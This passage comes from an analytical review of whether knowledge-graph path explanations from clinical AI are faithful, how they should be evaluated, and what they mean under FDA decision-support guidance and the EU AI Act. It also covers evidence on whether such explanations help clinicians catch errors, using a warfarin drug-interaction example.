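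Several other items also apply to paths. Causal validity matters because popular explanation methods show only correlations. A triple with the relation "inhibits" makes a causal claim that someone can check, while one with "associated with" does not. Narrative reasoning means relating an explanation to the patient's course over time. The seven warfarin triples give little basis for this because they record that the patient takes warfarin but not when treatment began or whether the last INR was already high. Troubleshooting involves comparing the explanations for right and wrong answers to see whether wrong answers come with recognizably worse paths.

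None of the 14 items directly assesses whether the explanation describes what produced the answer. Correctness sounds closest, but developers score it against the ground truth, as they do a model's accuracy. For a path, that means checking whether its triples are true. A hospital could therefore complete the checklist for a system that finds its paths after producing the answer. The gap is surprising because the checklist's introduction warns that post hoc methods don't reliably reveal how a model works.

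Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do include faithfulness, under the name fidelity. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four tests in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with the ground truth or with expert annotations.
3. Fidelity: the explanation agrees with the mechanism the model used.
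4. Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians do the task better or faster.

The first three tests need only existing data, so developers can discard poor explanations before they take up clinicians' time. The researchers ran these tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. When they changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the model's accuracy stayed stable but the heatmaps changed noticeably. The researchers set no pass marks, and the paper states that it does not represent FDA policy.

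### Adapting the tests to paths

Jin and colleagues wrote their criteria for medical images, and Lago and colleagues built theirs around heatmaps. CLIX-M is broader, but most of its measures assume a table of patient measurements with an importance score for each column. The ideas also apply to text and paths, but the measures don't.

| Test for images or tables | Equivalent for a path |
|---|---|
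| Rotate the image or change the X-ray dose | Reword the question, or write "co-trimoxazole" instead of "Bactrim" |
| Measure how far the heatmap overlaps the lesion | Measure how far the displayed triples overlap those that experts consider necessary |
| Resample the patients and recompute the importance scores | Repeat the question and count how often the same path appears |
| Scramble the model's weights or mask the highlighted region | Remove or replace the displayed triples |

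The usual overlap measure is intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It works for sets of triples too. If $E$ is the set of displayed triples and $R$ the set that experts consider necessary, the overlap is

$$\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E\cup R|}$$

Suppose the display contains the three triples from sulfamethoxazole to bleeding, and experts would add a fourth, that the patient takes warfarin. The overlap is then 3 out of 4, or 0.75.

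For fidelity, research on text already has suitable measures. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, list ERASER, a benchmark for language models that compares explanations with passages people have marked as the reasons. ERASER also has two measures of faithfulness. If $T$ is everything the model was given and $P(a\mid T)$ is the probability of its answer $a$, then

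$$\text{comprehensiveness}=P(a\mid T)-P(a\mid T\setminus E)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=P(a\mid T)-P(a\mid E)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the displayed facts are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those facts are kept, and it should be small. The table applies both measures to two hypothetical models that recommend nitrofurantoin and display the same path.

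| | All triples | Without the path | Path only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers from memory | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Model that uses the path | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The model that ignores the path has the better sufficiency score, because any set of facts is enough for a model that doesn't need them. A sufficiency score therefore means little without a comprehensiveness score. If a vendor keeps its model's probabilities private, customers can estimate them roughly by running each version many times and counting the answers.

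Testers should also check whether the model's prediction changes when they remove the region a heatmap highlights. Lago and colleagues present one heatmap as an example of higher fidelity because the heatmap changed a lot after they removed that region, although the prediction stayed the same. If the region had been decisive, the prediction should have changed too.

Paths also need a further check because they bring in outside facts, which can be false or out of date, while a heatmap points to part of a scan that the doctor can already see. A hospital should therefore add path validity, the source of each triple and the source's date to any of the three sets.

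### Scoring one warfarin path

Suppose a system puts triples in a model's prompt, and the model recommends nitrofurantoin for the patient on warfarin. Next to the answer, the system shows the path from sulfamethoxazole through CYP2C9 and warfarin to bleeding. The table lists how well this display meets the main criteria, with overlapping criteria combined.

| Criterion | Score | Evidence the score needs |
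|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Probably high | Doctors restate the path correctly in their own words |
| Clinical relevance | High | Several clinicians rate how far it bears on the choice of antibiotic |
| Plausibility | High | Pharmacists compare it with the reasons they would give |
| Actionability | Partial | Clinicians list what they would do next. The path rules out one drug but omits the kidney limit and the extra INR checks. |
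| Correctness | High | Someone checks each triple against current drug labels |
| Causal validity | High | Pharmacological evidence shows that the drug inhibits the enzyme |
| Consistency | Unknown | The path stays the same when testers reword the question or use a brand name |
| Confidence | Unknown | Testers count how often the path appears in repeated runs |
| Truthfulness | Unknown | The answer changes when testers remove or replace the decisive triple |
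| Informative plausibility | Unknown | Clinicians rate paths behind right and wrong answers without knowing which is which |
| Computational efficiency | Probably high | Testers time the display. Retrieval of this kind is fast. |
| Usefulness | Unknown | Clinicians decide similar cases with and without the path |

A pharmacist could check most of the favorable scores against the drug labels in a few minutes. Determining each of the five unknown scores requires running the system again or studying clinicians, so showing a hospital a few good paths isn't enough. If a database query had produced the recommendation, the query's trace would also establish whether the explanation was truthful, as long as the display included the condition that excluded sulfamethoxazole.

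### When plausibility and truthfulness disagree

Lago and colleagues describe a faulty image classifier that uses patient information in the background of the picture to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heatmap highlighting the background would be implausible, since no tumor is there, but it would be truthful, and very useful because it would expose the fault.

The same can happen with a graph. Suppose someone enters the false triple (nitrofurantoin, inhibits, CYP2C9) and deletes the true one stating that sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9. The system then recommends sulfamethoxazole and displays a path from nitrofurantoin to bleeding. This path accurately shows how the system reached its recommendation, and an experienced pharmacist would find it implausible and catch the error. A system that searched for a supporting path after answering might show only that sulfamethoxazole treats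 urinary tract infections. Because that path is true and plausible, the pharmacist would be more likely to miss the error.

Informative plausibility captures this difference. The next table compares two imaginary systems that are each right 90 percent of the time. In both, doctors judge the displayed path coherent for 95 percent of right answers, but the systems differ in how often doctors judge it coherent for wrong answers.

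| System | Wrong answers with a coherent path | Chance the answer is right if the path is coherent | Chance the answer is right if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a path after answering | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Displays the path it used | 20% | 98% | 36% |

The doctor learns almost nothing from the first system's paths, although most of them look good. With the second system, an incoherent path is a strong reason to stop and check. The invented 20 percent is optimistic, because a system that uses its path can still make mistakes that look sensible, such as following a valid path that ignores the patient's kidney function.

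This is a reason to question why Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity. They do so because an implausible explanation may lack meaningful insight, however well it reflects the model. But a developer who followed this order would discard the heatmap that exposed the faulty classifier before learning that it was truthful. Jin and colleagues put truthfulness first, which makes more sense for a tool meant to reveal errors. Lago and colleagues do add that developers should evaluate the two properties independently.

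### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam raise a more basic objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that trying to do so gives false reassurance. A heatmap for pneumonia may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature the model used there, such as the texture of the tissue or a flaw in the image. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for.

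They would rather developers validate models thoroughly, on patients at the original hospital and elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. Medicine already accepts treatments on evidence that they work. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials and experience showed that it was effective. The three see a use for explanations in finding faults in a model or auditing its behavior across many patients.

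A path leaves less for the doctor to interpret than a heatmap does, because it shows which enzyme is involved and how the drug affects it. But the objection still applies if the model didn't use the path to reach its answer. The path may even reassure a doctor more than a vague explanation would, because it is precise.

Validation also has limits. It measures how often a system is right, but a test set of a thousand patients may include nobody who takes warfarin and has poor kidney function. A graph also changes whenever a curator edits it, so last year's validation was done on a slightly different system. Ghassemi and colleagues could fairly reply that an untested explanation doesn't fill either gap. A hospital would do better to rerun a fixed set of cases after each edit, which is itself a form of validation.

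In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin accepts much of the criticism of post hoc explanations but instead recommends models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black-box model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also argues that for structured data with meaningful variables, models people can follow are often as accurate as black-box models, or nearly so.

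A fixed database query fits Rudin's recommendation well, because a pharmacist can read the rule that excludes enzyme inhibitors and see exactly what it will do. Her argument is weaker for free text, since no short list of rules can interpret a clinical note. A reasonable compromise is for a pharmacist to write the query and leave blanks for the model to fill in, so that the doctor needs to check only those blanks.

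Daghir-Wojtkowiak and colleagues, of the cancer consortium KATY, want evaluators to concentrate on whether a system gives safe and reliable outputs. They favor measures such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) because health professionals already trust them. They also discuss research by Anthropic that found human-readable concepts inside a language model, but they see little direct use for it in clinics.

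Validating the answers first is sensible, but a system that displays explanations then needs a test of whether its answers depend on the displayed facts. KATY plans to show doctors reasons taken from a graph, and sensitivity and specificity don't measure whether those reasons are the real ones. Developers can check this without looking inside the model, by replacing a triple and seeing whether the answer changes. Since this is a test of behavior, KATY could apply its own standard to its explanations.

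### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In US law, some clinical decision support software is not a medical device, and the FDA does not regulate it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the boundary. The guidance isn't binding. Software must meet four conditions to stay outside device regulation:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or continuous measurements.
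2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals and does not replace their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition makes explanation a legal matter. In the current text, which FDA (2026) reissued on January 29 with a minor correction, the agency recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, identify any that are missing, and give the user access to its sources, with the date or version of any guideline. To avoid overload, it should present the most relevant information first and offer further detail. A short path linked to a full log suits this recommendation.

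In the guidance's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes, partly because it describes how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline and reports missing data. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, partly because it doesn't show the doctor the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A tool that ranks treatments for depression also fails, because it doesn't supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient, and it leaves out the warnings on the labels.

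The warfarin system could probably stay outside device regulation. The guidance lists drug interaction alerts among software that can qualify, if they rest on current labels or similar sources. It also covers software that recommends a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the 2022 version required a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency doesn't say how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate.

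The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which can lead someone to follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. If the patient's bladder infection spread to the blood and became life-threatening, software that advised on immediate treatment would be a device however good its paths were. Developers could still sell it, but under device rules. Covington points out that the guidance doesn't define how urgent a decision must be for this to apply.

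Covington also notes that the guidance does not directly address generative AI, such as chatbots for clinicians. The guidance mentions machine learning as one kind of method that developers should summarize, but a summary of how a language model works would not help a doctor much in reviewing a particular recommendation.

### The EU AI Act and medical devices

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles concern explanation.

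Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

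Under the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person whom a decision significantly harms can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

This right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which leaves out most medical software. Annex III includes emergency patient triage and credit scoring. Medical devices usually count as high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I, and Article 86 doesn't cover devices classified that way. A bank that used AI to refuse someone a loan could therefore owe them an explanation under Article 86, while a hospital that used AI to choose their antibiotic would not.

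Lawmakers changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), partly because technical standards were late, according to its recitals. The high-risk obligations, which include Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as those in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

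Medical devices fall under the later date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under device law, which is true of the vast majority. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's rules apply directly, but the final compromise rejected this. The industry group MedTech Europe complained in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that machinery did receive an exemption. The same warfarin system could therefore fall outside device regulation in the United States but count as high-risk in the EU.

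The rules for devices could still become less strict. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection. The Commission may then limit the matching AI Act duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

A separate revision of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could go further. It would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members have a commercial interest in testing, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the revision could take medical devices out of the Act. The Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara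 votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Could an unfaithful path satisfy the law?

A system could recommend nitrofurantoin from parametric knowledge, then search the graph for a supporting path and display it with links to the drug labels. The path would be true and well sourced, but it would not have influenced the recommendation.

Whether the display passes under the FDA's guidance depends on what "basis" means. It could pass if "basis" means the medical justification for the recommendation, because the doctor can read the labels, confirm the interaction and decide without relying on the software, which is the law's aim. It fails if "basis" means whatever led the software to its recommendation. The guidance's wording fits this second meaning better, since it calls for the inputs used to generate a recommendation, the logic applied to the patient and the variables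 that influenced the result.

In practice, the display might well pass whether or not the facts it shows influenced the answer. The guidance recommends descriptions, validation results and sometimes usability tests, but no test of that influence. Developers also judge for themselves whether their software meets the four conditions, so the FDA may never look at it.

The first meaning is inadequate when the system is wrong. If it recommended sulfamethoxazole for a patient taking warfarin, the same search could find a well-sourced triple linking the drug to urinary tract infections as a treatment. The doctor could check that basis independently and find it correct. Under the guidance, a recommendation's inputs should not omit material information, and the interaction between the two drugs is clearly material. But software that looks only for supporting facts will leave the interaction out, and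 only a doctor who already knew about it would notice.

Articles 13 and 14 leave similar room, because neither tells developers to test faithfulness. Both do require that people can interpret the output correctly, which is hard to do with a false account of where it came from. Article 86 concerns the deployer's whole decision, so even a faithful path would not satisfy it alone. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An unfaithful explanation should fail that standard, because a loan applicant could disprove the stated reason, which never affected the result, and be refused again.

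The technical standards for Articles 13 and 14 could close part of this gap by requiring developers to replace the displayed facts in a sample of cases and report how often the answer changes.

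## Whether such explanations help clinicians decide

The fifth premise is that a clinician can use the display to catch mistakes. Testing this requires experiments in which clinicians make decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In a hypothetical trial, two similar groups of clinicians consider the same 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, but only one group sees the knowledge graph paths.

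| | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Agreement with the system | 90 | 94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 82 | 82 |

The clinicians shown paths agree with the system more often but make no more good decisions, because they accept two more right recommendations and two more wrong ones. The extra wrong acceptances could do more harm than the extra right ones prevent. Accepting sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin can cause a serious bleed, while rejecting nitrofurantoin may only mean that the doctor picks another suitable antibiotic.

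Trust ratings would not reveal this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, and reliance as a willingness or intent to rely on it. Neither definition depends on whether the system is right. In the invented trial, trust would probably rise along with agreement, and the hospital might conclude that the paths were working. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

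Some experiments record decisions but can't measure appropriate reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was right, so a participant who accepted all the advice would have got a perfect score.

### What professionals made of graph-based explanations

Clinicians seem to like explanations that draw on a graph. In *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (2025), two clinicians compared a graph-guided model's reasoning with a baseline model's on 115 cases. They preferred the graph-guided reasoning for clarity in 96.5 percent of cases, for coverage in 94.8 percent and for correctness in 98.3 percent. Because the baseline had not been tuned for the task, some of the preference may be due to tuning rather than the graph. The clinicians also made no decisions about patients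 in the comparison.

Building a system on a knowledge graph doesn't guarantee that doctors will understand what it displays. Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, asked ten oncologists at one hospital to say what they were thinking as they looked at predictions of lung cancer relapse. The model was trained on a knowledge graph of 1,348 patients and was right for 68 percent of a held-out group. To explain a prediction, the system displayed a few past patients whose data had influenced it.

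Seven of the ten oncologists said they were confused or misled once the explanation appeared next to the score. Some thought the score came only from the two or three patients on the screen. One rejected a comparison because the other patient had received a different treatment and operation. Others wanted to know which characteristics raised the risk, but the display didn't show this. Six could not see the system fitting into their working day, although four of them would use it if the developers changed it. The study is useful evidence about how well clinicians understand explanations, but it showed them similar patients rather than paths and did not measure treatment decisions.

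The best evidence in favor of paths comes from a pilot study of TxGNN, a neural network (not a language model) that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) trained it on a graph of 8 million links and had it explain each prediction with paths between the disease and the drug. They also tested whether the explanations were faithful. With only the links that the explanations rated as important, about 15 percent of the graph, the network scored 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.890 with the whole graph and 0.628 with only the other links.

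Twelve medical professionals then each judged whether 16 predictions were correct, as 12 of them were. Each participant saw four predictions with paths, four with only a confidence score and eight with two other displays of the graph. All the conditions drew on the same 16 predictions in varying order, so the predictions were equally accurate on average. Participants judged 79 percent of predictions correctly with paths and 54 percent with only the score.

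Anyone who accepted all 16 predictions would have been right 75 percent of the time. Without an explanation, the experts did much worse than that, so they must have rejected many correct predictions. With paths, they did slightly better than 75 percent. Much of the gain could therefore have come from a greater willingness to agree, which helped because most of the predictions were correct.

The pilot is too small to settle this. With 12 participants, four wrong predictions and four conditions, it produced only about 12 judgments of wrong advice per condition. The gain in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.044), without adjustment for multiple comparisons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and recommend a larger study.

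Most newer graph systems have not got even this far. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) introduces a collection of 15 papers that includes two graph-based systems with readable output. One covers diseases of the cornea's surface and shape, and specialists rated its interpretability in a pilot on 20 eyes. The other recommends diets and still awaits validation by experts and in clinics.

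### Explanations of biased advice

Larger experiments have tested other kinds of explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested image-based explanations. According to McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians read nine short cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. For six of the cases, they saw an AI model's predictions. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see these predictions with or without explanations, so both groups received the same kind of advice. Some of the models were deliberately biased.

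*From model failure to system harm* reports that among 457 clinicians, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not significantly protect them. The bias was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

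In this experiment, heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of an image mostly did not work as a warning. That is a serious problem for the idea that a faithful display of bad reasoning will alert the doctor. A faithful display makes it possible to notice an error, but the clinician still has to look at it, understand what it means and act on it.

Explanations can also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

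### Language models that give reasons or citations

Written reasons might work better than heatmaps because a doctor can follow them as an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three types of output from GPT-4, which has since been superseded. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the differential diagnosis listed five possibilities with short justifications, and the chain of thought gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard output.

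GPT-4's advice differed in accuracy between the three formats. It was right in 80 percent of cases with the chain of thought, 75 percent with the standard output and 65 percent with the differential diagnosis, counting only its first suggestion. Clinicians still did best with the chain of thought after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But on the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the chain of thought had no significant effect. Clinicians' accuracy on those cases was 94.0 percent with the chain of thought, 95.8 percent with the differential diagnosis and 89.6 percent with the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference.

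They also recorded how often the radiologists' own diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| Output | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

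Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the chain of thought as with the standard output, which included very little explanation. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the chain of thought was faulty than when it was sound, so they don't seem to have judged the answer by the quality of the reasoning. The groups rated the help they received about equally, although their accuracy differed.

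Citations are closer to what a graph offers, since they give the doctor something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Because the study recorded their unaided answers, it could calculate two rates that separate good reliance from bad:

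$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong answers replaced by right advice}}{\text{wrong answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right answers that met wrong advice}}$$

The first was 64.3 percent and the second 64.6 percent. So when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician saw the model's citations and gave up the right answer more than a third of the time. Accuracy still rose because beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

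The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer, and the study broke down both rates by that judgment to examine what it calls a "grounding-miscalibration effect". But its main comparison is between no AI and AI with citations. That comparison doesn't present the same advice with and without citations, so it can't show whether the citations made the physicians more or less careful.

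Doctors can also rely on a model too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. That study compared GPT-4 with conventional resources, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations either.

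### Automation bias and the cost of checking

*Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's suggestions, to aviation research and singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

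Doctors may not notice this tendency in themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Yet three participants recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced.

Automation bias also grows as advice becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A doctor can read a path quickly, but verifying it takes longer. To check the path from sulfamethoxazole to bleeding, a doctor would have to open a source for each of three triples, confirm that the source supports the triple, and consider whether the path omits anything important about the patient.

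Even reading takes time. In the TxGNN pilot, experts spent an average of 58 seconds on a prediction with paths and 18 seconds on one with only a confidence score. If a check takes $t$ seconds, a share $w$ of recommendations is wrong and a check catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones, the average time spent per error caught is

$$T=\frac{t}{w\,c}$$

Suppose that a check takes 40 seconds and catches half of all errors. If 20 percent of recommendations are wrong, a doctor needs an average of just under seven minutes of checking to catch one error. If only 2 percent are wrong, it takes more than an hour. A more accurate system therefore gives a busy doctor less reason to check, and the errors that remain are more likely to go unnoticed.

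A hospital could respond by asking for fewer checks, perhaps highlighting the path only when the recommendation conflicts with the doctor's first choice or the patient takes a high-risk drug such as warfarin. *From model failure to system harm* mentions another approach, in which software reduces automation bias by withholding some of its recommendations.

### Whether a path is easier to check than a heatmap

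Defenders of knowledge graphs can fairly reply that most of these experiments did not test anything like a path. A path leaves less to interpret than a heatmap does, and it can link to a drug label that confirms or refutes it. If the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had read that the biased models were relying on low bone density, more of them might have objected.

The TxGNN pilot offers some support, because it compared several displays of the same graph. Experts judged 79 percent of predictions correctly with paths, 67 percent with subgraphs and 54 percent with lists of related entities. But the difference between paths and subgraphs was not significant, and the pilot included neither a heatmap nor an ordinary written explanation. The study of 46 physicians suggests that sources alone are not enough, since participants with citations still abandoned many right answers.

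Checking sources is also better for catching false triples than missing ones. A doctor who opens a triple's source can discover that the triple is false, but reading the sources of the displayed triples won't reveal an interaction that the display leaves out.

None of these experiments separates the effect of graph paths from that of other kinds of explanation, and there seems to be no trial that does so with clinicians using a language model. Stan and colleagues recommend comparing clinicians with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and measuring error detection, appropriate acceptance and rejection, time and workload. To test graph paths, a trial would also need a third group that receives the same facts and sources in ordinary sentences. Comparing that group with the one given paths would show what the graph format adds.

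Such a trial would also need many examples of wrong advice, including both false triples and omissions. It would need roughly 90 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share of errors that doctors reject. If one recommendation in five is wrong, that means about 450 decisions per group, and more if each doctor makes many of them, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.
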